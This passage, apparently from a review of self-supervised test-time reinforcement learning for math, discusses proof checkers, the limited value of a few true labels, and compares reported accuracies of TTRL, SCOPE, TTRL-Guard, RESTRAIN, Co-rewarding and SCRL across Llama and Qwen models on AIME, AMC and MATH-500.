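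Proof checkers apply the same principle to mathematics by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language, so they can verify a single proof without a vote. But the formal statement has to match the intended problem. If the formal statement leaves out the baking, a checker can correctly accept a proof that the answer is $26.

True labels are the most direct outside information, but a few randomly chosen ones may barely change the overall update. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 40% of questions and the errors are unrelated. Correct answers for a random 10% of all questions would lower that share to 36%, which reduces misdirection by only about 5% in Wilson and colleagues' formula.

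Labels can do more if they target errors that many questions share, such as reading −3² as 9, because correcting the mistake on some questions could change the model's answers to others with the same term. Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers improved when every batch included some labelled images. This result may not carry over to mathematics, because images in a class share a label while mathematics problems usually have different answers. Even a small labelled set kept out of training can be used to detect when agreement is rising and accuracy is falling.

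### Comparing the gains

Lin and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by testing several methods on the same models. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard has a clear lead only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of that lead comes from AIME 2025, where it scored 24.1% and TTRL scored 15.6%, a difference of two or three problems.

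Lin and colleagues and Liao and colleagues report the same TTRL scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2024 and AMC, so code checks can be compared with SCOPE and TTRL-Guard on those two benchmarks. Accuracy on AIME was 13.3% with TTRL, 17.1% with either SCOPE or code checks, and 19.5% with TTRL-Guard. Accuracy on AMC was 31.3% with TTRL, 34.2% with code checks, 36.8% with TTRL-Guard and 38.7% with SCOPE. On these tests, imperfect code checks did no better than SCOPE or TTRL-Guard, which use only the model's own outputs.

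The MATH-500 results can't be compared in the same way, because the TTRL baseline is 52.1% in one study and 61.6% in the other. This gap is larger than the gain from either code checks or TTRL-Guard.

RESTRAIN and Co-rewarding both trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO and tested it on MATH-500, but their scores for the untrained model differ by about three points. It is therefore fairer to compare how much of the gap between majority voting and correct answers each method closed. RESTRAIN closed about 77% of it, and Co-rewarding's combination of a teacher and reworded questions closed about 57%. The comparison is still rough because the training settings also differed.

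Yan and colleagues compare SCRL with RESTRAIN on AIME 2024 and AMC, using Llama 3.1 8B. SCRL scored higher on AIME (21.9% to RESTRAIN's 16.7%) but lower on AMC (36.1% to RESTRAIN's 40.0%). The RESTRAIN scores come from greedy decoding and the SCRL scores from averages over 16 samples, so the results don't establish which method is better.
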